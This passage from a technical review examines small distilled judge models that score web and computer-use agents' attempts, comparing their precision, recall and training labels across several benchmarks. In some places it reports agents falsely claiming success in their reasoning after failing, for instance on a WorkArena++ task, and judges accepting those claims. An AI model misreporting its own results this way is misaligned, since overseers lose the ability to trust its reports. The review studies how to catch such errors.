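SeekJudge also divides the work into stages, but its small model learns all of them. One role describes what changed on the screen after each action, and another identifies which button or field the agent clicked. Together they write a timeline of the attempt. A third role reads the timeline and, if it needs more evidence, asks a question about one screenshot. In the dentist example, it might ask which location the search box shows. A fourth role looks at that screenshot and answers. The third role can ask up to eight questions before it scores the attempt.

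Wan and colleagues created the training data by having DeepSeek-V3.2 ask the questions and give the scores, while Gemini-3.0-Flash filled the other three roles. They recorded what each role read and wrote, then trained a single 9B model on all of it. The model therefore learns which evidence to look for as well as what to conclude from it.

The researchers also tried to improve the teacher before copying it. They refined the prompt that defines success for DeepSeek, using about 20 trajectories that a person had scored by hand. This was a sensible use of a little human work, because one correction to the prompt can improve thousands of labels.

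Another option is to correct the student after distillation. *WebArbiter* (2026) does this for a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which compares possible next actions. The student first learns to reproduce a teacher's reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct verdicts, which reduces biases it picked up from the teacher. On the paper's own benchmark, the model scored 9.1 points higher than GPT-5. The same method should work for outcome reward models, but unlike distillation alone, it requires some trajectories with reliable labels from people or rule-based checks.

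### How much evidence should the judge read?

WebRL's reward model reads only the final page, OpenWebRL-Judge-8B reads three screenshots, and WebJudge selects from all of them. A judge that reads too few screenshots can miss a mistake, but reading all of them also causes problems. Xue and colleagues compared three judges, all using GPT-4o, on attempts by OpenAI's Operator, which often produced more than 100 screenshots. Pan and colleagues' design, which uses the final screenshot, agreed with people 71.7% of the time. WebVoyager's judge, which reads every screenshot, reached 76.7%, and WebJudge reached 81.8%. Both simpler designs also became much less accurate as attempts got longer.

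The WebVoyager judge reads the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues blame false claims in those answers for many of its false positives. WebJudge doesn't rely on the final answer, which protects it from such claims but could also make it miss an error, such as when the agent finds the right page and then reports the wrong price.

Wan and colleagues tested the effect of extra screenshots more directly by always including the screenshot that settled the verdict and adding others from the same trajectory. The judge's F1 score fell as they added more screenshots, but not when they added meaningless images that took up the same number of tokens. So input length wasn't the main problem. The other screenshots probably distracted the judge because they looked relevant. For instance, an early screenshot of an empty cart could seem to contradict a later one that shows the order.

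Accessibility trees raise the same issue. A tree gives a page's exact text and can include details that are hard to see in a screenshot, such as whether a box is ticked. But it may not describe what a picture shows, so it might not help a judge check whether a cereal box has a character on it. With GPT-4o as the judge, Lù and colleagues measured 69.8% precision with the tree and 68.1% with the final screenshot, so neither was clearly better. Adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision.

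Lù and colleagues prompted large models but didn't train them for the task. A student that trains on both inputs might learn which parts to ignore, so the result may not hold for distilled judges. Training also makes the student depend on the kind of input it learned from. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B learned from histories with a browser message after every action, but the trajectories in *AgentRewardBench*, for example, don't include those messages.

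## How many labels are needed, and which should be kept?

Researchers have trained distilled judges on as few as 860 teacher verdicts and as many as 100,000. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B was trained on 12,500. Three projects show how much the choice of labels, as well as the number, can matter. All three built judges for computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs as well as browsers.

### 860 verdicts from one browser

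Sun, Liu and colleagues (*SEAgent*, 2025) wanted an agent to teach itself unfamiliar software, with an open model judging its attempts. Their judge, the World State Model, captions every screenshot of an attempt. It then decides whether the agent succeeded, and points out redundant steps and the first error.

Its training data came from 43 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of virtual-computer tasks with rule-based checks. Two agents attempted the tasks, and GPT-4o judged and captioned the attempts. The researchers kept only the judgments that matched the checks, which left 860, or about 20 per task. They also had GPT-4o describe what changed within each of 1,000 pairs of screenshots taken before and after an action. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both sets using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

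The measured gain from training depends on how many screenshots the untrained model is given. On *AgentRewardBench*, the untrained model's precision was 64.1% with only the last screenshot and 25.4% with all of them. With all of them, the trained model reached 71.6%, which is 7.5 points above the first figure, 46.2 points above the second, and close to GPT-4o's 72.1%.

The larger figure mostly reflects how badly the untrained model handled long sequences of screenshots. On OSWorld, 20% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded, as had 18% of those it rejected, so its verdicts were almost worthless. Sun, Liu and colleagues suspect that its original training included few such sequences. A few hundred examples may fix that problem without teaching the model much about what counts as success.

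The judge also worked outside Chrome. On OSWorld's office and professional software, its precision was 69.3%, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model given the last screenshot and 70.4% for GPT-4o. This is encouraging, although the judge had been trained on attempts by the same two agents that produced the test attempts. Without the descriptions of screen changes, its precision was 65.0%. Such descriptions are easy to add because they need neither a verdict nor a check.

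### Five times the labels and ten times the model

*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, used nearly the same method at a larger scale. It collected 4,700 judgments from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on attempts at WebArena and OSWorld tasks. It again kept only judgments that matched verified outcomes and added descriptions of screen changes. The student model was Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

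CODA's 72-billion-parameter judge is a useful comparison for the World State Model because the two projects have much else in common. CODA's judge had ten times as many parameters and over five times as many labels, but its precision on *AgentRewardBench* was only 1.9 points higher, at 73.5%. Before training, the 72B model had scored 64.5%, almost the same as the 7B model.

The larger judge looks somewhat better on recall. CODA's judge accepted 79.0% of successful attempts, while Wan and colleagues list 72.2% for the World State Model. That gives F1 scores of about 76% and 72%. But the untrained 72B model already had an F1 of about 73%, so the larger judge's advantage may come more from its size than from its extra labels. *AgentRewardBench* also includes WebArena tasks, which only CODA's judge had trained on.

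Training helped much less on scientific software. On 377 attempts at tasks from ScienceBoard, precision rose from 41.5% to 43.7%, and recall stayed at 80.1%. The starting figure needs some caution, since *SEAgent* gives exactly the same number for this model on OSWorld. Sun, Cao and colleagues then ran the judge four times on each attempt, with some randomness, and accepted the attempt only if all four verdicts were positive. Precision rose to 58.6%, while recall fell to 75.3%. Varying the resolution of the screenshots and adding the untrained model to the vote raised precision further, to 69.5%. On this software, repeated votes improved precision far more than training on 4,700 labels did, but they also multiply the compute needed for each verdict.

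### What filtering removes

Both teams filtered out the teacher's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with known outcomes. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts, of which 200 succeed, and the teacher accepts 160 of the successes and 55 of the failures. These invented counts roughly match GPT-4o's measured reliability on OSWorld. Without filtering, about a quarter of the "success" labels (55 of 215) would be wrong. Filtering removes those 55 labels, along with the 40 successes that the teacher wrongly rejected.

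However, filtering removes the trajectories as well as the labels. The unfinished cereal purchase from earlier would be one of the 55. The student isn't taught to call it a success, but it also misses the chance to learn that it was a failure. The filtered data therefore lacks the failures most likely to fool a judge. WebRL's reward model could learn from such cases, because checks labeled its 12,200 training samples whether or not another model agreed.

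After filtering, every remaining verdict matches the check's, so the teacher adds only the written reasoning and captions, which a check can't supply.

Filtering also limits the data to tasks that already have checks, which are the tasks where a developer least needs a judge. Sun, Liu and colleagues could have extended their data from the 43 Chrome tasks to all 339 feasible tasks in OSWorld, but not to new tasks without checks.

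The checks can be wrong too. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and colleagues found that rule-based checks accepted only 55.9% of the attempts that humans judged successful. Filtering with such checks discards a good label when the teacher correctly accepts an attempt that the rule rejects, and keeps a bad label when the teacher makes the same mistake as the rule.

Whether filtering is worthwhile therefore depends on the teacher. Wan and colleagues ran a judge built on OpenAI's Codex agent over about 1,000 trajectories with rule-based labels, and the judge disagreed with the rules on 71. A person who didn't know which verdicts came from the judge sided with it on 48 of these. Filtering out the disagreements would have discarded 48 correct labels to remove 23 wrong ones. Filtering made more sense with GPT-4o as the teacher in 2025 than it would with a teacher this accurate.

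### Testing the teachers first

To get labels for tasks without checks, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) first tested which models could supply them. Its benchmark contains 1,019 attempts on live websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and 800 passed review by other annotators. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families then attempted the 800, taking up to 100 steps.

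Three people independently judged each attempt after reading every screenshot, thought and action. They had to count an answer as a failure if the agent didn't find or confirm it on the computer, even if it was correct. All three agreed on 75% of attempts, and two senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

A harder subset, OSReward-Hard, has 284 attempts, most of which had divided the annotators. About 70% are failures, many of which look like successes.

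The researchers tested 27 models, giving each the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, followed closely by GPT-5.5. The best open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, reached about 86%, while small open models scored much lower. On the hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same as that of a judge that rejects everything.

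Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task, which made up two-thirds of all mistakes. The judges seemed to rely heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas changing which screenshots the judge received shifted accuracy by less than half a point.

### From the test to 100,000 labels

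These results shaped the training set, OS-Shepherd-100K, in several ways.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues kept an attempt for training only if several strong judges were nearly unanimous and the strongest ones all agreed. About 85% of attempts passed. They could drop the difficult cases because a training set, unlike a benchmark, doesn't have to include them. They chose this filter over a single teacher because every judge had the same bias, and over a simple majority vote because voting had improved on the best single judge by only about a point.

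They also varied the number of screenshots between judges. In the test, this had changed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts, although the changes cancelled out and barely affected average accuracy. They do affect training labels, because each label is a single verdict. Varying the screenshots exposes some of these unstable labels and prepares the student for different kinds of input.

Because the verdict depended so much on text, they kept the full action history and trained the student to write out its reasoning. They took the reasoning for training from Gemini 3.1 Pro where possible, because mixing several judges' writing styles had made early training unstable. They also collected many failures to counter the judges' tendency to grade too leniently.

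The resulting training set is smaller than its name suggests. About 322,000 verdicts, roughly four per attempt, yielded 96,600 samples for supervised fine-tuning. These samples cover 70,000 attempts, because an attempt can appear twice, once with a plain verdict and once with added ratings of the agent's efficiency and side effects. Web tasks make up 44% of the samples. Another 3,100 samples were used in a later round of reinforcement learning.

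The paper describes the labels as verified task outcomes, but the only verification is that the judges agreed. The researchers can therefore use tasks that have no other check, but they also keep any mistake that all the judges make. Such mistakes could be fairly common, since the judges tended to fail on the same attempts. The paper gives no error rate for the labels.

Like filtering against checks, requiring agreement removes difficult cases. The reinforcement learning stage restores some difficulty by using mostly failed attempts that look successful. These were chosen because the fine-tuned student usually got them wrong but sometimes got them right when sampled with randomness. The student earns a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, which still means one that matches the other judges, and 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format.

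### How far training closed the gap

Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained two judges this way, starting from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Figures below are percentages. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so a judge can't raise it by rejecting everything.

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Accuracy, hard subset | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
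|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 79.2 | 54.8 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 | 95.2 | 78.6 | 58.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7 | 98.9 | 59.9 | 39.4 | 55.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 60.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 82.2 | 92.4 | 74.5 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
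| OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B | 85.6 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

On the full benchmark, the 9B model narrowed its gap with Claude Opus 4.8 from 13 points to 3.6 by becoming much stricter. It now accepts 14% of failures, down from 40%, but rejects 13% of successes, up from 1%. Its precision works out at about 82%, up from 65%. This is probably a good tradeoff for training an agent, since false positives usually do more harm than false negatives.

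The 9B model gained almost 21 points of accuracy on the hard subset, but any stricter judge would score higher there because most of the subset consists of failures. Its balanced accuracy rose by only 6 points, closing less than half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. It still trails Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B on this measure, although neither had special training. However, those two models accept far more of the hard failures, so they might be a worse source of rewards.

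The larger student did no better on the full benchmark. It has about four times as many parameters but uses only around 3 billion of them for each token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

The stricter behavior also carried over to WebArena, whose tasks were not in the training data. Most attempts there had failed, and a judge that rejected all of them would have agreed with WebArena's checks more often than the untrained 9B model did. After training, the 9B model performed about as well as the frontier models. The researchers didn't use either judge to train an agent.

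### Labels from people

Human verdicts don't depend on existing checks or carry over a teacher model's bias, but published web or computer-use reward models trained mainly on such verdicts are hard to find.

The closest candidate is ByteDance's UI-TARS-2, an agent that also acts as its own outcome reward model on open-ended web tasks. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers improved its judging with "targeted data annotation" and reinforcement learning. They don't say who did the annotation, how many labels they collected or how much the labels cost. People labeled 300 attempts for testing, on which UI-TARS-2 scored an F1 of 83.8% with a fairly high false positive rate. It also has 230 billion parameters, so it wouldn't be a small judge even if people had supplied all its labels.

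Wan and colleagues used human labels more sparingly. They used about 20 labeled attempts to guide their teacher's prompt, and other human verdicts to help fit the small regression model that turns SeekJudge's seven ratings into a decision. Most of the verdicts used for fitting came from the benchmarks on which they tested the judge, but F1 changed by less than two points when they held out the attempts being scored. Adjusting a distilled judge this way needs far fewer human labels than training one from scratch.

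Cost is the obvious reason to avoid human labels. *OSReward* gives no price, but it reports that labelling and reviewing the benchmark took about 800 hours. Three people read each of the 1,128 attempts that reached them, so one reading took at most 14 minutes on average. At that rate, judging each of OS-Shepherd's 70,000 attempts once would take around 16,500 hours, or eight years of full-time work.

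Labeling a set the size of *SEAgent*'s, with 860 attempts, would be much more manageable. Reading each attempt once would take about 200 hours and cost about $4,000 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. The annotators for *OSReward* also had to write down their reasons, so human labeling could produce reasoning as well as verdicts for a student model to learn from.

Verdicts from a single person would also contain errors. Pairs of *OSReward* annotators agreed 83.3% of the time before review. If their mistakes were independent and equally common, each annotator would be right about 91% of the time, only slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8. People would therefore be most useful for labeling the attempts on which the model judges disagree, but both kinds of filtering discard those attempts.

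### What can the comparison show about scale?

| | World State Model | CODA's judge | OS-Shepherd-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several strong judges |
| Labels | 860 | 4,700 | 96,600, plus 3,100 for reinforcement learning |
| Kept if | Verdict matched a check | Verdict matched a verified outcome | Judges nearly unanimous |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen3.5-9B |
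| Test | *AgentRewardBench*, precision | *AgentRewardBench*, precision | *OSReward*, accuracy |
| Untrained | 64.1% (last screenshot) or 25.4% (all) | 64.5% | 76.7% |
| Trained | 71.6% | 73.5% | 86.1% |

The World State Model shows that fewer than a thousand labels can make a small model a useful judge, at least when the small model's main weakness is specific, such as handling long inputs. But the table can't show how much each additional label helps, because almost everything else also differs between columns.

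The teacher's accuracy may matter more than the number of labels. GPT-4o scores 81.0% on *OSReward*, so a student that copied it perfectly would score lower than OS-Shepherd-9B, however many verdicts it trained on. Filtering the labels can raise this limit, but only on tasks with checks.

SeekJudge and OS-Shepherd-9B are a closer comparison because both started from Qwen3.5-9B. SeekJudge was trained on about 11,000 attempts, fewer than a sixth as many as OS-Shepherd-9B. Wan and colleagues tested both on 278 difficult attempts with human labels, and SeekJudge had the higher F1, 74.2% to 68.4%. The result isn't neutral, because they built both the test and one of the judges. It also doesn't show that OS-Shepherd-9B's extra labels were useless, since SeekJudge can query individual screenshots before it decides. An untrained 8B model using the same procedure scored 71.3%, so the procedure probably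 explains much of the lead.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that OS-Shepherd stopped improving after one pass through its data. This suggests that repeating the same labels doesn't help, but new attempts at different tasks still might. Training one base model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples from the same collection would directly test whether more labels help. None of the three projects tried this, although OS-Shepherd-100K is public and large enough. Until someone does, a developer could reasonably start with about a thousand varied labels and add more only while accuracy on a separate, human-labelled set keeps rising.

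## How much judging accuracy is lost?

In the few direct comparisons on human labels, small distilled judges have scored between half a point and four points below their teachers. Most published figures don't make this comparison. A student's agreement with its teacher is the easiest figure to obtain, but it counts the teacher's mistakes as correct answers. Agreement with human labels avoids that problem, but it shows how much accuracy distillation lost only if the teacher is scored on the same test set.

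### Agreement with the teacher

Yang and colleagues tested OpenWebRL-Judge-8B on 500 held-out attempts from different stages of agent training, all labeled by GPT-4.1, the judge's teacher. The student agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of the attempts, with an F1 of 92.1%. WebJudge-7B, GPT-4o and the larger open model Qwen3-VL-32B all scored lower on both agreement and F1, though some had high precision or high recall.

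An accuracy of 89.8% means that the student and GPT-4.1 disagreed on 51 of the 500 attempts. Combined with an F1 of 92.1%, this implies that they agreed on about 297 successes and 152 failures. GPT-4.1 therefore accepted between 59% and 70% of the attempts, depending on how many of the 51 disputed attempts it accepted. A judge that accepted everything would have had an F1 of 75% to 82% on this test, so 92.1% is good but less remarkable than it might seem.

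How the disagreements split also matters for training. If the student accepted all 51 disputed attempts, it accepted a quarter of the attempts GPT-4.1 rejected. If it accepted half of the disputed attempts, that share was about 14%.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the teacher's judgments. Xue and colleagues ran their GPT-4o judge three times on the same attempts at temperature zero, and the agents' measured success rates still varied, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 points. If GPT-4.1 is similar, even a perfect copy of it wouldn't reach 100% on this test.

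Like WebRL's test against rule-based checks, this test favors the judge that was trained on the kind of label used for scoring. If GPT-4.1 mistakes a full shopping cart for a purchase, a student that makes the same mistake is marked correct, and GPT-4o is marked wrong if it notices that the agent never checked out. On the human labels of *AgentRewardBench*, the student's F1 is slightly below GPT-4o's.

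### What teacher agreement implies about human agreement

Let a be the share of attempts on which the student agrees with the teacher, and b the share on which the teacher agrees with people. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the student agrees with people whenever it copies a correct verdict or departs from a wrong one. Its own agreement with people, c, must therefore satisfy

a + b − 1 ≤ c ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

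OpenWebRL-Judge-8B agrees with GPT-4.1 on 449 of 500 attempts, so a = 0.898. Yang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4.1 agrees with people on these attempts, so b = 0.84 here is only an illustration. GPT-4.1 would then be wrong on 80 attempts, and the student's accuracy would depend on how many of its 51 disagreements with GPT-4.1 are among those 80.

| Where the student departs from the teacher | Teacher's errors corrected | New errors | Agreement with people |
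|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the teacher is right | 0 | 51 | 73.8% |
| At random | 8 | 43 | 77.0% |
| Where the teacher is right 60% of the time | 20 | 31 | 81.8% |
| Only where the teacher is wrong | 51 | 0 | 94.2% |

So a student that agrees with its teacher 90% of the time could be ten points worse than the teacher or ten points better. If q is the share of disagreements on which the teacher is right, the student's loss of accuracy is

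b − c = (1 − a)(2q − 1).

The student is as accurate as its teacher when q is one half, and more accurate when q is lower. Neither extreme in the table is likely. The two models probably disagree mostly on difficult attempts, where the teacher is wrong more often than usual, so the true loss is probably smaller than the seven points that random disagreement would cause.

### How accurate are the teachers?

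The value of b depends on the teacher, and *AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al.) is the best-known test of teachers for web tasks. It was built to compare model judges with human experts, and contains 1,302 trajectories from agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. The agents' 351 tasks come from WebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena, the harder WorkArena++, and VisualWebArena, whose tasks require the agent to understand images.

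Six researchers with experience of web agents labeled the trajectories. They reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and could open the website if the screenshots weren't enough. For each trajectory they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had risked unwanted side effects, and whether it had kept repeating actions without making progress. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

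The 89.3% agreement between annotators comes only from the GPT-4o agent's attempts at 100 WebArena tasks, so agreement might differ on the other benchmarks.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges on 1,106 of the trajectories. The published precision and recall figures imply that 295 of these, or 27%, were successes, so we can estimate how many mistakes each judge made.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positives | False negatives | Agreement with experts |
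|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 106 | 50 | 86% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 99 | 70 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 147 | 30 | 84% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 220 | 52 | 75% |
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 32 | 130 | 85% |

NNetNav is an earlier method in which one model summarizes what changed during the attempt and another rates the attempt from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 or higher count as success.

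None of the model judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one accepted were failures. Lù and colleagues consider this too low for selecting training data, because the agent would learn from many failed attempts.

GPT-4o agreed with the experts 86% of the time, about as often as the rule-based checks did and not far below the 89.3% agreement between two annotators. But it made three times as many false positives as the checks, and fewer than half as many false negatives. Since false positives usually do more harm in training, the checks would probably make a better reward on these tasks.

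False negatives can still distort comparisons between agents. The checks gave the Qwen2.5-VL agent a higher success rate than the GPT-4o agent (19.5% versus 16.3%), but the experts gave it a lower one (22.3% versus 31.3%). The GPT-4o judge ranked all four agents in the same order as the experts, but it overrated the Qwen2.5-VL agent by nine percentage points and the Llama agent by only half a point. A judge's bias on one agent may not reliably predict its bias on another.

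### Four common mistakes

Lù and colleagues also read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common kinds.

Sometimes the agent misreads the page, and a judge without the screenshot accepts its description. This happened with the product in the wrong row. In other cases, the agent falsely claims success in its reasoning. In one WorkArena++ task, the agent tried several times to filter a list by a unique ID, failed each time, and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

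A judge can also miss a detail of the instruction, as when the agent found the cereal but didn't buy it. Finally, it can misinterpret an action. One user asked how long it takes to drive from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent displayed the travel time but then used the action that reports a task as impossible. The judge accepted the attempt, citing the time on the screen.

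All four examples are false positives. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of error occurred, so it isn't clear which is most worth fixing.

Choosing what a distilled judge reads can prevent some of these mistakes. OpenWebRL-Judge-8B reads screenshots but not the agent's reasoning, so it should be harder to mislead about what was on the page, although false claims can still reach it through the final answer. Missed details and misunderstood actions are harder to prevent this way, because the judge already has the evidence it needs.

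### Precision depends on the agent

The low precision on *AgentRewardBench* is partly a result of how rarely the agents succeeded. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successes and 15% of failures. If the agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts, the judge's precision is

0.80p / (0.80p + 0.15(1 − p)).

| Agent's true success rate | Precision | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 84.5% |
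| 30% | 70% | 83.5% |
| 60% | 89% | 82.0% |

An agent may start training near the top of this table and later move toward the bottom, so most of the attempts a judge accepts early on could be failures.

In *AgentRewardBench*, for example, the GPT-4o judge with the accessibility tree had the same precision, 63.0%, on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. But it accepted about 20% of the failures on VisualWebArena and only 6% on WorkArena++. Agents succeeded about half as often on WorkArena++, so a much lower false positive rate reduced precision just as much. GPT-4o also accepted a smaller share of the successes there, 56% against 86% on VisualWebArena.

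Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 83% of successes and 13% of failures. At those rates, GPT-4o's precision would be about 90% for an agent that succeeded 60% of the time. But the rates may change, because a stronger agent's failures can be harder to recognize.

### Do stronger agents make judging harder?

Xue and colleagues' results on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, suggest that they do. At least two people labeled each attempt by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. WebJudge agreed with these labels 83.6% of the time when it used GPT-4o for every step, 85.7% with o4-mini, and 87.0% when the small WebJudge-7B selected the screenshots.

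A larger model still gave the verdicts, so the 87.0% isn't the accuracy of a distilled judge. It does suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model can take over the selection of evidence without measurable loss. The small model improved agreement by 1.3 points if o4-mini gave the verdicts, or by 3.4 points if GPT-4o did.

The three agents held out of WebJudge-7B's training data provide a fairer test. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns are calculated from the published success and agreement rates.

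| Held-out agent | Success rate, according to people | Agreement, GPT-4o | Agreement, o4-mini | Agreement, WebJudge-7B | Failures accepted, GPT-4o | Failures accepted, o4-mini | Failures accepted, WebJudge-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 28 | 10 | 9 |
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 | 81.8 | 83.7 | 86.3 | 37 | 17 | 15 |

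For example, GPT-4o's verdicts differed from people's on 18.2% of Operator's attempts and overstated its success rate by 10.5 points. False positives therefore made up about 14.4% of attempts and false negatives about 3.8%, since the two rates must add up to 18.2% and differ by 10.5 points. People judged 38.7% of the attempts to be failures, so GPT-4o marked 37% of those failures as successes.

On average, the version with WebJudge-7B agreed with people on 86.0% of attempts by held-out agents, compared with 82.3% for GPT-4o and 84.1% for o4-mini. Its lead was slightly larger here than on agents from its training data, so there is no sign that it had only learned patterns specific to those agents. But the held-out agents probably attempted the same 300 tasks, so the comparison doesn't test the judge on unfamiliar tasks or websites.

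All three versions accepted a larger share of failures from Operator than from Agent-E. If GPT-4o had had the same error rates on Operator as on Agent-E, its precision on Operator would have been about 90%, but it was 80%. One reason may be that a strong agent's failures are subtler, such as a filter with the wrong price range. Operator's attempts were also much longer, which makes a mistake easier to miss. Failures could likewise become subtler and attempts longer as a policy improves during training, so a judge that performs well on early attempts needs to be tested again on later ones.

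GPT-4o overestimated the success rate of every agent, by an average of 7.8 points, while o4-mini and the version with WebJudge-7B underestimated all of them, each by an average of just under 4 points.

### Current frontier judges

*AgentRewardBench*'s original scores are from early 2025, and newer judges have exceeded 70% precision. WebJudge reached 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini. Xue and colleagues note that the o4-mini version was too conservative, rejecting many attempts that people had accepted.

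*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found a similar pattern with current models. On *AgentRewardBench*, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had precision between 77% and 89% but recall of only 35% to 65%. These judges reject more than a third of the successes, so they behave more like the rule-based checks than like the typical prompted judge of 2025, which accepted too many failures.

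A strict judge may still be good at telling success from failure and only need a lower threshold. Subramanian also reports AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and guessing would score 0.5. Opus 5.5 scored 0.933, GPT-5.6 scored 0.918 with reasoning and 0.907 without, and Haiku 5.5 scored 0.874.

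Small models did surprisingly well on this measure. Kev-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, scored 0.887, and pplx-decider 1.2, a hosted model, scored 0.921. Both are "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed answers without writing any text. These results come from single runs on fairly small samples, so differences of a point or two mean little. They still suggest that a small judge can rank attempts almost as well as a frontier model, and that some of the apparent loss of accuracy may come from a poorly chosen threshold.

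A stricter frontier judge passes fewer false positives on to its student, but the student may learn to reject many good attempts. It might help to lower the teacher's threshold before it labels the training data, or to adjust the student's threshold afterwards using a small set of human labels.

### Students and teachers on the same labels

Wan and colleagues provide the most detailed direct comparison. They scored SeekJudge-9B, a version of its teacher, and a human expert against human verdicts on 278 attempts. The teacher version ran the same procedure as SeekJudge-9B with much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.0-Flash.

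| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
| Teacher version of SeekJudge | 64.0% | 90.3% | 74.9% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Same procedure with untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.6% | 96.4% | 71.3% |

The student's F1 is only 0.7 points below the teacher's, but F1 understates how much the judges differ. Most of the recall figures are consistent with about 145 of the 278 attempts being successes. If so, a judge that accepted every attempt would have an F1 of about 69%, so the useful range of F1 runs only from about 69% to 100%.

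The same total gives a rough count of errors. The teacher accepted about 74 of the 133 failures, the student about 54, and the untrained model more than 100. The student rejected about twice as many successes as the teacher but made slightly fewer mistakes overall. It agreed with the human labels about 71% of the time, compared with about 68% for the teacher and 81% for the human expert. If these rates carried over to training, the student would be a better source of rewards than the teacher.

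Two features of the test make this comparison less clear. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the student's training data, but the teacher in the table uses a newer DeepSeek model, so the student's actual teacher might have scored lower. Wan and colleagues also ran SeekJudge with its teacher models to choose the attempts, and kept only those that the models did not confidently judge a success or a failure. These were cases the teachers found difficult, so the teacher might have a clearer lead on ordinary attempts.

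The loss was larger when the judges had to find individual mistakes. The teacher's F1 for identifying the steps where an agent went wrong was 45.7%, compared with 38.0% for the student and 27.3% for the untrained 8B model. A student may therefore learn to recognize failure without becoming as good at locating its cause. This matters more for a developer who uses step scores in the reward than for one who uses only the final verdict.

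Two other projects allow a similar comparison. The World State Model, trained on filtered labels, came within half a point of GPT-4o's precision on *AgentRewardBench*. OS-Shepherd-9B, from Sun and colleagues, was 3.6 points less accurate than the best frontier judge on *OSReward*. But its teacher was a panel of judges, and there is no score for the panel's combined verdict.

Results for the two small models designed for web agents don't show how much judging accuracy is lost. GPT-4o was one of WebJudge-7B's four teachers, and the full GPT-4o pipeline scored lower than the version with WebJudge-7B, but the two may also have used different larger models for the final verdict. Yang and colleagues tested OpenWebRL-Judge-8B on the expert labels of *AgentRewardBench*, but neither they nor the original study, which covered 12 judges, tested GPT-4.1 on those labels.

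A small amount of human labeling could fill this gap. When the student and GPT-4.1 agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the 51 attempts they disagree on affect the difference in their accuracy. *OSReward*'s annotators needed roughly 14 minutes per attempt, and at that rate one person could label all 51 in about 12 hours. This would measure the difference in accuracy with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

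## Does an agent trained on a small judge end up as good?

Yang and colleagues trained the same web agent with GPT-4.1 as the judge and again with an 8-billion-parameter judge distilled from it. The two agents averaged 68.4% and 68.3%, respectively, over three benchmarks. This is good evidence that the small judge can replace the large one, although the paper reports no repeat runs and language models scored the results. A third agent, trained with an undistilled 8B judge, did much worse.

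### The same agent with two judges

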